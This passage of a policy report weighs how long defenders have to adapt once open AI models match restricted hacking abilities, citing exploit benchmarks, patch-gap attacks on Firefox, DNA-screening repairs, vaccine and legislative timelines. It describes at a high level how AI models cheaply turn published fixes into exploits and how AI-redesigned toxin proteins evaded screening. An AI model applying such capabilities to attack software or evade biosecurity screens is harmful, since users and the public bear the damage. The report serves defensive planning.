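By June the defenders' lead at finding flaws may have almost disappeared. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month, and SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos in the security company Semgrep's targeted tests of finding vulnerabilities. Researchers could also find many of the same flaws without Mythos, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and the security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI tools had already beaten Mythos in several tests. Aisle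 sells those tools, so its claim needs independent confirmation. If these reports are right, defenders led for about two months at finding flaws and more than four months at building exploits.

Defenders still had an advantage after June despite their shorter lead, because a defender who finds a flaw can ask the software's maker to repair it, while an attacker who finds one still has to build an exploit. However, attackers with the skill to write their own exploits could now use an open model to look for targets.

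### From finding a flaw to repairing it

Within about a month and a half, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws, and most partners had found hundreds of serious ones in their own software, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Cloudflare, which runs services for websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Microsoft said its regular security updates would keep getting larger for some time, apparently because of what Mythos Preview had found.

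Mozilla gave the clearest account of repairs. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that Mythos Preview had found. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that a similar scan of Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model had found fewer than a tenth as many. Mozilla owns the code, employs people who know it and can send updates directly to users, so it could fix the flaws without waiting for anyone else.

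Companies also repaired many flaws without the restricted model. HotHardware reports that businesses using Claude Security, a service built on the publicly available Opus 4.7, repaired 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. So some of the spring's repairs would probably have happened even if Mythos Preview had never existed.

Work on open-source software went much more slowly. Volunteers often maintain it, and other people build it into their own products. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, then published running totals on a web page. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals to a mailing list for open-source security. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the figures since April. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing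 Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded them as of 8 September, about ten days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. The last row of the table below gives the totals that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November.

| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 2,096 | At least 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

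When attackers could first download GLM-5.3, Anthropic had reported only about 2,100 flaws, and maintainers had repaired between 202 and 629 flaws. The number reported more than doubled in the next two months, so most of the warnings about open-source software came after the head start had ended.

The September figure for repairs is a minimum because Anthropic counts repairs in two places. In November its summary page gave 629, but its public ledger, which lists individual findings, marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the lower number and reports that maintainers fixed 15 more flaws between September and November. Anthropic publishes the details of a finding in the ledger only after the private repair period ends, which may explain why the ledger lags behind the summary. Even by the higher count, maintainers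 had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

The delay began before maintainers heard about the flaws. Six outside security firms check the findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 94 percent of the ones they reviewed as real. Anthropic says that human review limits the whole process, and that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because there are not enough people to write and send the reports.

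Anthropic tried to get round this limit by giving maintainers more of the work. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan of their own software and judge the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

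Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, had received 45 reports by 6 November. Of the 34 he had published, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as minor, and nine still awaited a decision. He had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the published reports he had judged, although they came from a programme with a claimed success rate of 94 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the firms' rate covers findings they checked before sending and counts a flaw as real even if a maintainer would never repair it. Stenberg's experience is probably a better guide to the work that unchecked reports create for a volunteer. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

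Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Garrity also cites this rise as proof of his warning that if findings sat unreported, other people would find and fix the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own, so the rise shows that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice. The company admits that it had reported many of these duplicates to maintainers, and it lowered three of its totals in November as a result.

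Other evidence better supports Garrity's underlying worry. In June, VulnCheck identified several flaws that maintainers had apparently repaired before Anthropic reported them. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Aisle had found that flaw and supplied the repair well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic deserves less credit for these repairs, but users were protected earlier.

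No one has published how many users installed the repairs. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a repaired version, and warns that this does not mean people have widely installed it. One repaired flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, would have let criminals convincingly imitate banking or email sites. A home router that contains wolfSSL remains vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the repaired version in an update and the owner installs it. For such devices, the number of flaws repaired by August is a poor measure of how many households were safe by then.

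### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7 percent). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would typically differ by about 2.3 percentage points by chance, so the 1.5-point difference does not show that Mythos Preview is better.

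Anthropic also gave both models 100 randomly chosen tasks from a private test that requires a model to take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That difference is too small to rank the two models. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed every task. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, did too, so the new model had gained an ability that earlier open models lacked.

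A working attack can also be cheap. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 Flash produced one from two Chrome flaws that were already public. This took eight hours and cost $20.40, with 20 minutes of human supervision. Such an attack threatens only people who have not updated their browser, but that is a large group at any given moment.

The comparison supports Anthropic's argument for restricting the most dangerous models, though Fasano and colleagues, who ran the tests, concede that the same abilities can help defenders. Independent testers found that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models by more than the ExploitBench scores might suggest.

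The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with many dependent steps, and the model completed three of them at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models. By August those models were better than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview and still trail them.

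For defenders, the match with Mythos Preview matters most. In April, Anthropic judged that level of ability too dangerous to release without better safeguards. By September, anyone who could rent enough computing power had roughly the same ability.

### Attacks on repaired software

Publishing a fix can help attackers. An open-source project usually adds a fix to its public code before it releases the new version to users. In the time between, which security researchers call the patch gap, an attacker can work out from the fix which flaw it removes. Doing this before the update arrived once took a lot of time and skill, so few attackers tried.

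*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Visiting the attacker's web page, without clicking on anything, would have let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer, including saved passwords. Firefox has about 200 million users.

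Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. They spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox because they first had to build a realistic test environment and try their methods. A criminal group would also have to pay some of this cost, but only once.

The researchers spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. They warn that this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early tests suggested that it might beat GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

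Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair 271 flaws in Firefox in the spring, but the browser was still vulnerable in the autumn. Each new repair its engineers published could point attackers towards a flaw that users still had. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Either the spring scan had missed it or Mozilla had introduced it later. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

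Glasswing itself adds to the problem, because the more flaws defenders find, the more repairs they publish, and every published repair could give a clue to an attacker with GLM-5.3. Defenders still have reason to look for flaws, since a flaw that nobody repairs stays open to everyone who finds it. But getting repairs to users quickly now matters about as much as finding the flaws.

Mozilla and Google have moved Firefox and Chrome to weekly updates. Suppose a fix becomes visible at a random point in the release cycle and reaches users in the next version, and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw. The attack would then work for about 12 days on average if updates came every four weeks, and for less than two days if they came weekly. If the attacker needed only 12 hours, the attack would work for about three days with weekly updates. Real figures would be higher because some fixes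 spend longer in test versions and some people do not restart their browsers for days.

Ament and colleagues think a weekly schedule may still be too slow. They advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the public more quickly. Keeping fixes private is harder for open-source projects, whose contributors expect to see and review changes. It may also protect software only for a limited time. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows security fix changed from the finished program, without its source code, and the researchers expect open models to get better at this too. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

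### October's disclosures and Lambert's second thoughts

In October, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The flaws included one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service companies use to store their code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. Late in the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and hackers may have stolen billions.

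The surge in disclosed flaws has at least two explanations, and both probably apply. Attackers may have been using the new open models to find flaws, which would make the surge a sign of danger. Defenders may also have been using AI to find flaws first, in which case many of the disclosures are repairs in progress. Anthropic's own programme accounts for little of the surge. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the 93,450 catalogued worldwide that year.

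As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws in real attacks, including a critical one in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. Garrity concludes that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated. But if Glasswing had worked perfectly, attackers would also have used almost none of the flaws it found, because users would have had the repairs first. The figure therefore does not show whether Glasswing prevented attacks or mostly found flaws that attackers did not want.

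Evidence of harm from AI-built attacks in general is also thin. By late May, well before GLM-5.3 existed, Google had confirmed the first case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The theft at Binance does not by itself show which tools the thieves used, and hackers stole large sums from cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed. He accepted that a leak would have caused more security incidents, but expected it to speed up existing trends rather than create a new kind of danger. He also said that people who warned about open weights had made a prediction that events could disprove, and were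 "set up to be wrong".

The October disclosures made Lambert less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that he largely stands by the claim but is "nervous about it", and notes that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He now expects an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for it. He thinks the word suits people who already expected a difficult period but understates the trouble for everyone else. Even so, he believes that people are good at "muddling through" such problems.

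Lambert's critics had told him that he had refuted a claim no one made, because nobody in AI safety had predicted a true disaster. He went back to check and found that in April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Wiblin's statement supports Lambert, but Anthropic's is hedged enough to be consistent with almost any outcome except calm. Lambert considered Zvi Mowshowitz's warning of "chaos" more reasonable, and said that so far the chaos had affected only those who run large digital services.

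Lambert also points out that Epoch AI's Firefox attack needs more than a flaw, because a criminal has to set up a website and get people to visit it before they update. This is a fair point about a single attack, but it is less reassuring when each new attack costs about $1,000, since a criminal can try many websites and versions.

The larger weakness in his original claim is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. Attackers with the same ability in April would have faced a version of Firefox that still contained the 271 flaws. A quiet September suggests that an open model of this strength is tolerable after defenders have had a head start, but it does not show whether it would have been tolerable without one.

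Lambert could reply that the head start achieved little for most software. By the end of August, maintainers had repaired at most 629 open-source flaws out of tens of thousands of candidates, yet little visible harm followed. Perhaps attackers would never have exploited the rest. But the companies that make the biggest targets, such as browsers and operating systems, repaired their software quickly, and many break-ins are discovered only months later.

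Measuring how much the delay and Glasswing helped defenders would require comparing what happened in 2026 with two alternatives. In the first, Anthropic would have published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Thousands of small firms would have had the model, but so would criminals, and the firms might have ended up better or worse off. In the second, Anthropic would have kept the model private without giving it to any defenders. Other tools would still have found some of the same flaws, as Aisle's did in OpenSSL, so the difference from what actually happened would show Glasswing's own contribution. The published counts cannot provide either comparison, however accurate they become.

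Researchers could still measure part of the effect. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 only on versions of Firefox from September onwards. If it ran the same test on Firefox 149, the last version before the 271 repairs, and gave the model only what was public at the time, the difference in cost would show how much harder those repairs had made an attack. The model's training data might include some of the later repairs, so the researchers would have to check for that. Even a rough result would be a better measure of the head start's value than the number of flaws found.

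## What can be done in months and what takes years

Defenders have roughly four to seven months between a closed model gaining a new hacking ability and an open-weight model matching it, plus any time a delayed release adds. Toner lists some defences that people can finish in that time, such as better security software, and others that have usually taken years, such as new vaccines.

### Repairing and replacing software

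A programmer can often write a fix for a software flaw in a day or two, but it protects users only once they install it. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, so most of their users can have a fix within days of its release. Changing the update schedule takes longer. Google announced in March 2021 that it would shorten the gap between Chrome versions from six weeks to four, and it made the change in September. Businesses that test each version before installing it also had to adjust.

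Writing new code has become much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI translated a program of more than half a million lines into a safer programming language in 11 days.

Most important systems are harder to update than a browser. A programmer who blogs as jyn wrote in September, soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, that finding and fixing flaws had become the easy part and that "the hard part is deployment". Engineers may have to visit a machine in person, or update a few machines at a time so that one bad update doesn't stop a whole service. Microsoft stopped supplying free security updates for Windows Server 2012 in October 2023, so a power company that still uses it would have to replace it and check that all its other programs work on the new system.

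jyn wants governments to set deadlines for repairs and pay for them, especially at hospitals and local councils. Without this, jyn expects organisations to collect long lists of warnings that nobody deals with.

### Updating the software that screens DNA orders

Companies such as Twist Bioscience make DNA to order for laboratories. They first screen each order with software that compares it with the sequences of known toxins and viruses.

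In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann ran an experiment, entirely on computers, to test whether AI could get a toxin past DNA-screening software. They used freely available protein-design programs to produce thousands of altered versions of ricin, a highly potent toxin. These had different building blocks from the original, but a computer predicted that they would keep its shape and might keep its effect. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. One screening tool flagged only about 23 percent of the altered proteins, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

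Horvitz and Wittmann then brought together 12 people from eight organisations, including two DNA suppliers and several makers of screening tools, to repair the software. They followed the practice of computer security teams, which keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready. The confidential work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), and the group waited to publish until the repair was in wide use. Horvitz dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023 in *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on his website. *Science* published the results almost two years later, on 2 October 2025, in Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

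After the repair, the tools caught an average of 97 percent of the altered proteins most likely to work and missed about one in 33, according to the group's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. eWeek gives an average of 72 percent for all the altered proteins. The 97 percent figure is the better measure of safety, because a protein that does not work cannot be used as a weapon.

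Delaying a release could not have gained time for this repair, because the protein-design programs were already public. The group instead kept the weakness secret, which protected people only as long as nobody else thought of the same trick. Jake Beal, who worked on the repair at the research company RTX BBN Technologies, saw no point in excluding people who could have repeated the experiment within hours.

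The repair has held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 toxin and virus sequences, most of them altered by AI, into short pieces, because a criminal might order the pieces separately and join them later. Two of the four repaired tools reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 letters of DNA. The third missed many short pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening tools, so a test by outsiders would be useful.

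Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as AI improves. Current design programs rarely produce working proteins that share less than 30 percent of their building blocks with the original. Once they can do so reliably, suppliers will need software that predicts what a sequence does, and no such software is ready for use. The ten months were spent improving existing tools, so they are weak evidence of how long it would take to invent a new kind.

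### Masks, disease monitoring and vaccines

Both Toner and Esvelt recommend stockpiling protective equipment. How long this takes depends on how much factories can make. Giving a million essential workers a disposable mask every day for 90 days, for example, would take 90 million masks, and factories with spare capacity for 500,000 a day would need six months to make them. Reusable masks would cut the order to one million, plus filters, and factories making 10,000 a day could finish the masks in 100 days. A government that chooses reusable masks and orders them in the first weeks could have its stockpile before the new ability spreads.

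The speed of disease monitoring depends on laboratories and experts who are already in place. When Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola, broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, health authorities declared an international emergency 12 days after the World Health Organization (WHO) received the first reports. The same step took 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, according to Lurie and Kelland (2026), who give both figures in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*. Both work for CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. Other countries and diseases do worse. *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress towards the 100 Days Mission, found that outbreaks in 2025, including mpox and measles,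 exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection.

The 100 Days Mission aims to have safe and effective vaccines, along with tests and treatments, within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Modellers estimate that vaccines on that schedule would have saved more than eight million lives in the Covid pandemic, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. The first Covid vaccine was authorised in December 2020, almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published.

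CEPI hopes to reach 100 days by doing most of the work before an outbreak. It wants to develop vaccines against known threats, gather data on most of the dangerous families of viruses, and secure factory capacity for one to two billion doses. Its five-year plan starts in 2027 and needs $2.5 billion. IPPS published its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) in January. According to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*, the report concluded that the 100-day target was not possible in many areas because of falling budgets and dependence on a few funders.

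The Bundibugyo outbreak was close to a best case for fast vaccine development, because researchers already had candidates and money arrived quickly. Swissinfo's *Ebola vaccine* reports that CEPI signed its first contracts within two weeks, and that the global vaccine alliance Gavi offered manufacturers up to $40 million to expand production before anyone knew whether a vaccine would work. Volunteers received the first trial doses 80 days after the first reported case. Early trials like these test safety and the immune response in a small number of people, but do not show whether a vaccine prevents the disease.

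On day 100 of the emergency, the outbreak was still spreading. By 13 September it had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). On 26 October, more than five months after the first reports, the disease still had no approved vaccine, according to allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026). Researchers tested the first vaccine against the more common species of Ebola during the West African outbreak that began in 2014, but regulators did not approve it until 2019.

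Governments can also lose the ability to respond quickly. A division of the US National Institutes of Health that helped run the trials of the first Ebola vaccine no longer exists, its former associate director, Elizabeth Higgs, told WXXI News (*What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain*, 2026). She said that two years earlier, the division would already have begun an emergency response.

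### Changing how people prove who they are

AI can copy a voice or write a convincing message cheaply, so banks may need new ways to check who their customers are. The switch from magnetic stripes to chips on payment cards gives some idea of how long that could take. A thief can make a working card by copying a magnetic stripe, which holds the same data for every purchase, but not by copying the data from one chip purchase, because the chip produces a new code each time.

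British banks tested chip cards with PINs in Northampton in May 2003, and from 14 February 2006 most customers had to enter a PIN to pay by card in shops. In August 2011, Visa announced its plan for chip cards in the United States. From October 2015, losses from counterfeit cards fell on whichever of the bank and the shop had not adopted chips. Petrol stations had to replace the card readers inside their pumps, and the card companies postponed the stations' deadline twice, to April 2021.

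Card companies could press shops through their contracts to adopt chip cards, without waiting for a new law. Even so, the American switch took more than four years in shops and almost ten at petrol pumps. Criminals could still use stolen card numbers for online purchases, which don't require the chip.

A bank that recognises callers by their voices can switch that feature off in a day and ask for a password instead, because it only has to change its own systems. Introducing a new proof of identity that every bank and shop accepts would probably take years.

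### Passing a law

New York's RAISE Act requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025 and first passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is 22 months after the bill was introduced, although the legislature first passed it within three.

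The European Union's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, will first apply to firms more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them in April 2021 as part of its AI Act. Most of the rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU then postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

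Even the postponement took about eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

Legislatures can act much faster after a disaster. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments can also use powers they already have, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required Anthropic to get a licence to export two of its models.

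### The durations compared

| Measure | Who must act | Shortest documented time | Usual time, or a slower case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a repair to browser users | One company, then its users | Up to a week | Up to four weeks | Ament and colleagues |
| Speed up a browser's release schedule | One company and its business customers | About six months | — | Google |
| Translate a large program into a safer language | One engineer with AI | 11 days, before release | About a year for three engineers | Sumner |
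| Repair DNA-screening software | Eight organisations, then DNA suppliers worldwide | Ten months | — | Microsoft |
| Declare an epidemic emergency after the first reports | National authorities and the WHO | 12 days | 138 days | Lurie and Kelland |
| Give the first trial doses of a new vaccine | Developers, regulators and volunteers | 80 days | Years | Lurie and Kelland; Swissinfo |
| Get a new vaccine approved | Developers, regulators and thousands of volunteers | Almost 11 months, for Covid | About five years, for the first Ebola vaccine | WXXI News for Ebola |
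| Move to chip cards | Banks, shops and makers of card readers | Under three years in Britain | More than four years in American shops, almost ten at petrol pumps | Visa for the United States |
| Bring a new law into force | Legislators and a president or governor, or the EU's institutions | 45 days, after a disaster | 22 months in New York, over six and a half years in the EU | Mondaq; National Law Review |

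A dash means there is no second example to compare. The shortest times come from well-run or well-funded efforts, so a government planning its defences should expect most measures to take longer.

### What sets the pace

One company can repair a browser for hundreds of millions of people, while thousands of hospitals each have to repair their own systems. A large number of participants slows a measure down even if each one works at a reasonable speed. Suppose each organisation takes *m* months on average to install a repair, with the same chance of finishing in any month, and works independently of the others. The expected time until the last of *n* organisations has finished is then

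*m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) months.

If organisations take two months on average to adapt, a group of ten needs about six months for all of them to finish, and a group of a thousand needs about 15. After five months, about 82 of the thousand would still be exposed. Real organisations don't act independently, since a deadline or a well-publicised attack can make many of them act at once, but the last few usually take far longer than the average.

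How much the last few adopters matter depends on the protective measure. If 918 of 1,000 hospitals have repaired their software, those 918 are safer even if the other 82 have not. But a criminal trying to get around DNA screening can choose the supplier, and one supplier with old screening software could sell him what the others refuse to make. A repair that reaches 92 percent of suppliers may therefore give much less than 92 percent of the protection. Although only eight organisations developed the repaired screening software, they needed suppliers around the world to adopt it.

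Physical goods take time to produce, even when everyone agrees they are needed. Petrol stations can get new card readers, and governments can get masks, only as fast as factories make them. Paying for extra factories in advance, as Gavi did with vaccines, shortens the wait, but the buyer loses the money if nobody needs the product.

Vaccine trials on people take time because researchers have to wait for the body to respond, and recruiting more volunteers doesn't make an immune response develop faster. They also need an outbreak in which enough people encounter the disease to show that the vaccine works in practice. They can't run this kind of trial during the adaptation buffer for a weapon that nobody has used, and they may not know which virus to prepare for.

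Legal procedure is slow partly on purpose, because public consultation, negotiations and notice periods let people object to a bad law and give firms time to comply. About 12 of the 22 months the RAISE Act took were notice between the governor's signature and the date the law takes effect. A government could shorten that notice, but firms would then have less time to set up the safety procedures the law requires.

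### Which steps AI makes faster

AI has already sped up the search for software flaws, and it can write code far faster than people can. Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage much of the computer's memory by hand. Memory mistakes caused crashes and wasted memory, and attackers can often exploit such errors. Rust, another language, rejects most of these mistakes before a program can run.

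Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, usually with one copy translating a file, two others looking for errors, and a fourth correcting them. They translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it benefits from an impressive comparison, though the finished code is public.

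The translation relied on an unusually thorough set of tests. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and Sumner could use them unchanged because they were written in another language. An old program that controls a power station may have few tests, so engineers would have much less reason to trust a translation of it.

Even with AI and those tests, the team still needed to be cautious before release. When Sumner merged the translation into Bun's main code on 14 May, it had passed every test, but he was "not yet confident enough to release it". Anthropic began using it inside Claude Code on 17 June. By July the team had fixed 19 errors that the translation had introduced. One affected only the finished version that users run, which skips certain checks, because the translation had put a necessary step inside one of them. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found that Bun's latest full release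 was still the old version from 12 May, although anyone could install a preview of the new one.

A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, describes the effect on the whole project. If AI makes one part of a job *s* times faster, and that part used to take a fraction *p* of the total time, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that testing and release take 66 days however the code was written, which is the time from 14 May to 19 July. By hand, the project would take 365 + 66 = 431 days, so *p* is about 0.85. AI made the writing about 33 times faster, but the whole project would become only about 5.6 times faster, taking 77 days. The real improvement was smaller still if the full release came later than 19 July.

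The same calculation gives a much smaller gain for vaccines. If AI had produced a finished Bundibugyo vaccine on the day of the first report, researchers would have saved at most the 80 days before the first doses. In late October, about three months after those doses, there was still no approved vaccine. AI cannot replace a trial, but it may help researchers choose better candidates, which would save time if it prevented failed trials.

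AI could speed up part of the slow work of deployment. jyn suggests using it to build tools that help people move to newer versions, and to test that an update can be reversed if it fails. Engineers would have more time to release fixes and agree with other companies on when to announce them. A hospital would still have to decide when it can switch off a machine that patients depend on. AI also helps attackers, who can now build a working attack from a published browser fix in as little as 12 hours, so faster fixes do not always leave users less exposed.

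### What fits into four to seven months

To protect against hacking in this window, defenders can mainly fix software that one company controls and updates automatically, such as a browser or a phone's operating system. The company may also have time to adopt a faster release schedule if it decides early. Some organisations can protect old equipment without replacing it. For example, a power company might disconnect an old control computer from the internet in a day, although its engineers would then have to travel to the site to use it.

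For biology, where the lag may be different, a government could buy reusable masks in four to seven months if factories have enough spare capacity. It could also train staff and sign contracts with laboratories and trial sites in advance. CEPI is paying to keep trial sites in Africa ready, with trained staff and working equipment, so that researchers can begin a study as soon as an outbreak starts. Such a network takes more than a few months to set up, but each site is useful as soon as it is ready.

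Repairing the DNA-screening software took ten months, so even a seven-month delay would have been too short. A second repair might go faster because the participants now know each other and have a tested method. They could also begin work when a danger is forecast, without waiting for someone to demonstrate it. Horvitz began by asking what existing tools might make possible, and found the weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it.

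Defenders can start the other measures during the adaptation buffer but not finish them. A hospital can order replacements for its oldest computers, but it may need years to install them all. Legislators can introduce a bill, though it will rarely be in force before the buffer ends, and banks can agree on a new standard for proving identity before most shops have the equipment to use it. Researchers can begin work on screening software that predicts what a protein does, without knowing when it will be ready. They can also prepare the manufacturing method and trial sites for a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet, but they cannot start developing the vaccine until somebody identifies the virus.

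## Whether the time is used and when another month is worth its cost

A developer can postpone a release, but it cannot make hospitals and software companies use the extra months. Alexander doubts on Astral Codex Ten that the public will accept the cost of preparing before any damage occurs. Nobody has measured whether people use the time when an AI model's release is delayed. The closest measured case is time-limited disclosure, in which a security researcher privately tells a software maker about a flaw and publishes the details on a set date. Until then the maker, like defenders during a delayed release, knows what is coming, while most attackers do not.

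### What software makers do before a flaw is public

A software company has less reason to fix a flaw quickly than its customers would like, because the customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a company that decides when to release the fix. In the model, a company left alone usually takes longer than is best for society, and the public body can speed it up by shortening the secret period.

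Real companies seem to behave this way. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a flaw made the company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Companies therefore did work on secret flaws, but at roughly 40 percent of their speed after publication.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tried to get faster repairs without publishing the flaws first. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let each software maker choose the publication date. Many repairs took over six months and some never came, according to the team's policy FAQ, last updated in July 2025 (Google Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero therefore gave makers 90 days and said it would publish the details on the last day if no repair was ready. It later added an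 extension of up to 14 days for makers that committed to a repair within the extra time.

Between February 2015, when extensions began, and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during an extension. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3 percent, without a fix. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021 (Schoen, 2022).

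Some early figures look better than they should. Google (2015) reported that makers had met the deadline for 95 percent of the flaws that Project Zero had both reported and seen repaired since the previous October. This left out some of the slowest cases, because a flaw reported in December could be counted only if its maker had repaired it in under 90 days.

The later figures have a different weakness. Schoen warns that makers may treat Project Zero's reports as special, because the team is trusted and actually publishes. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of others without a deadline. Some of the gain may therefore have come from putting off other repairs. A fixed release date for an AI model good at hacking could also pull money and staff away from dangers with no set date.

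For browsers, Schoen could separate the time spent writing a repair from the time spent delivering it. Chrome's programmers took about 5 days on average to write a repair, and users waited another 25 for a version that contained it. For WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari, the figures were 12 and 61 days. A deadline therefore has to speed up delivery too, and it sometimes does. Google Project Zero reports that one company doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the deadline policy.

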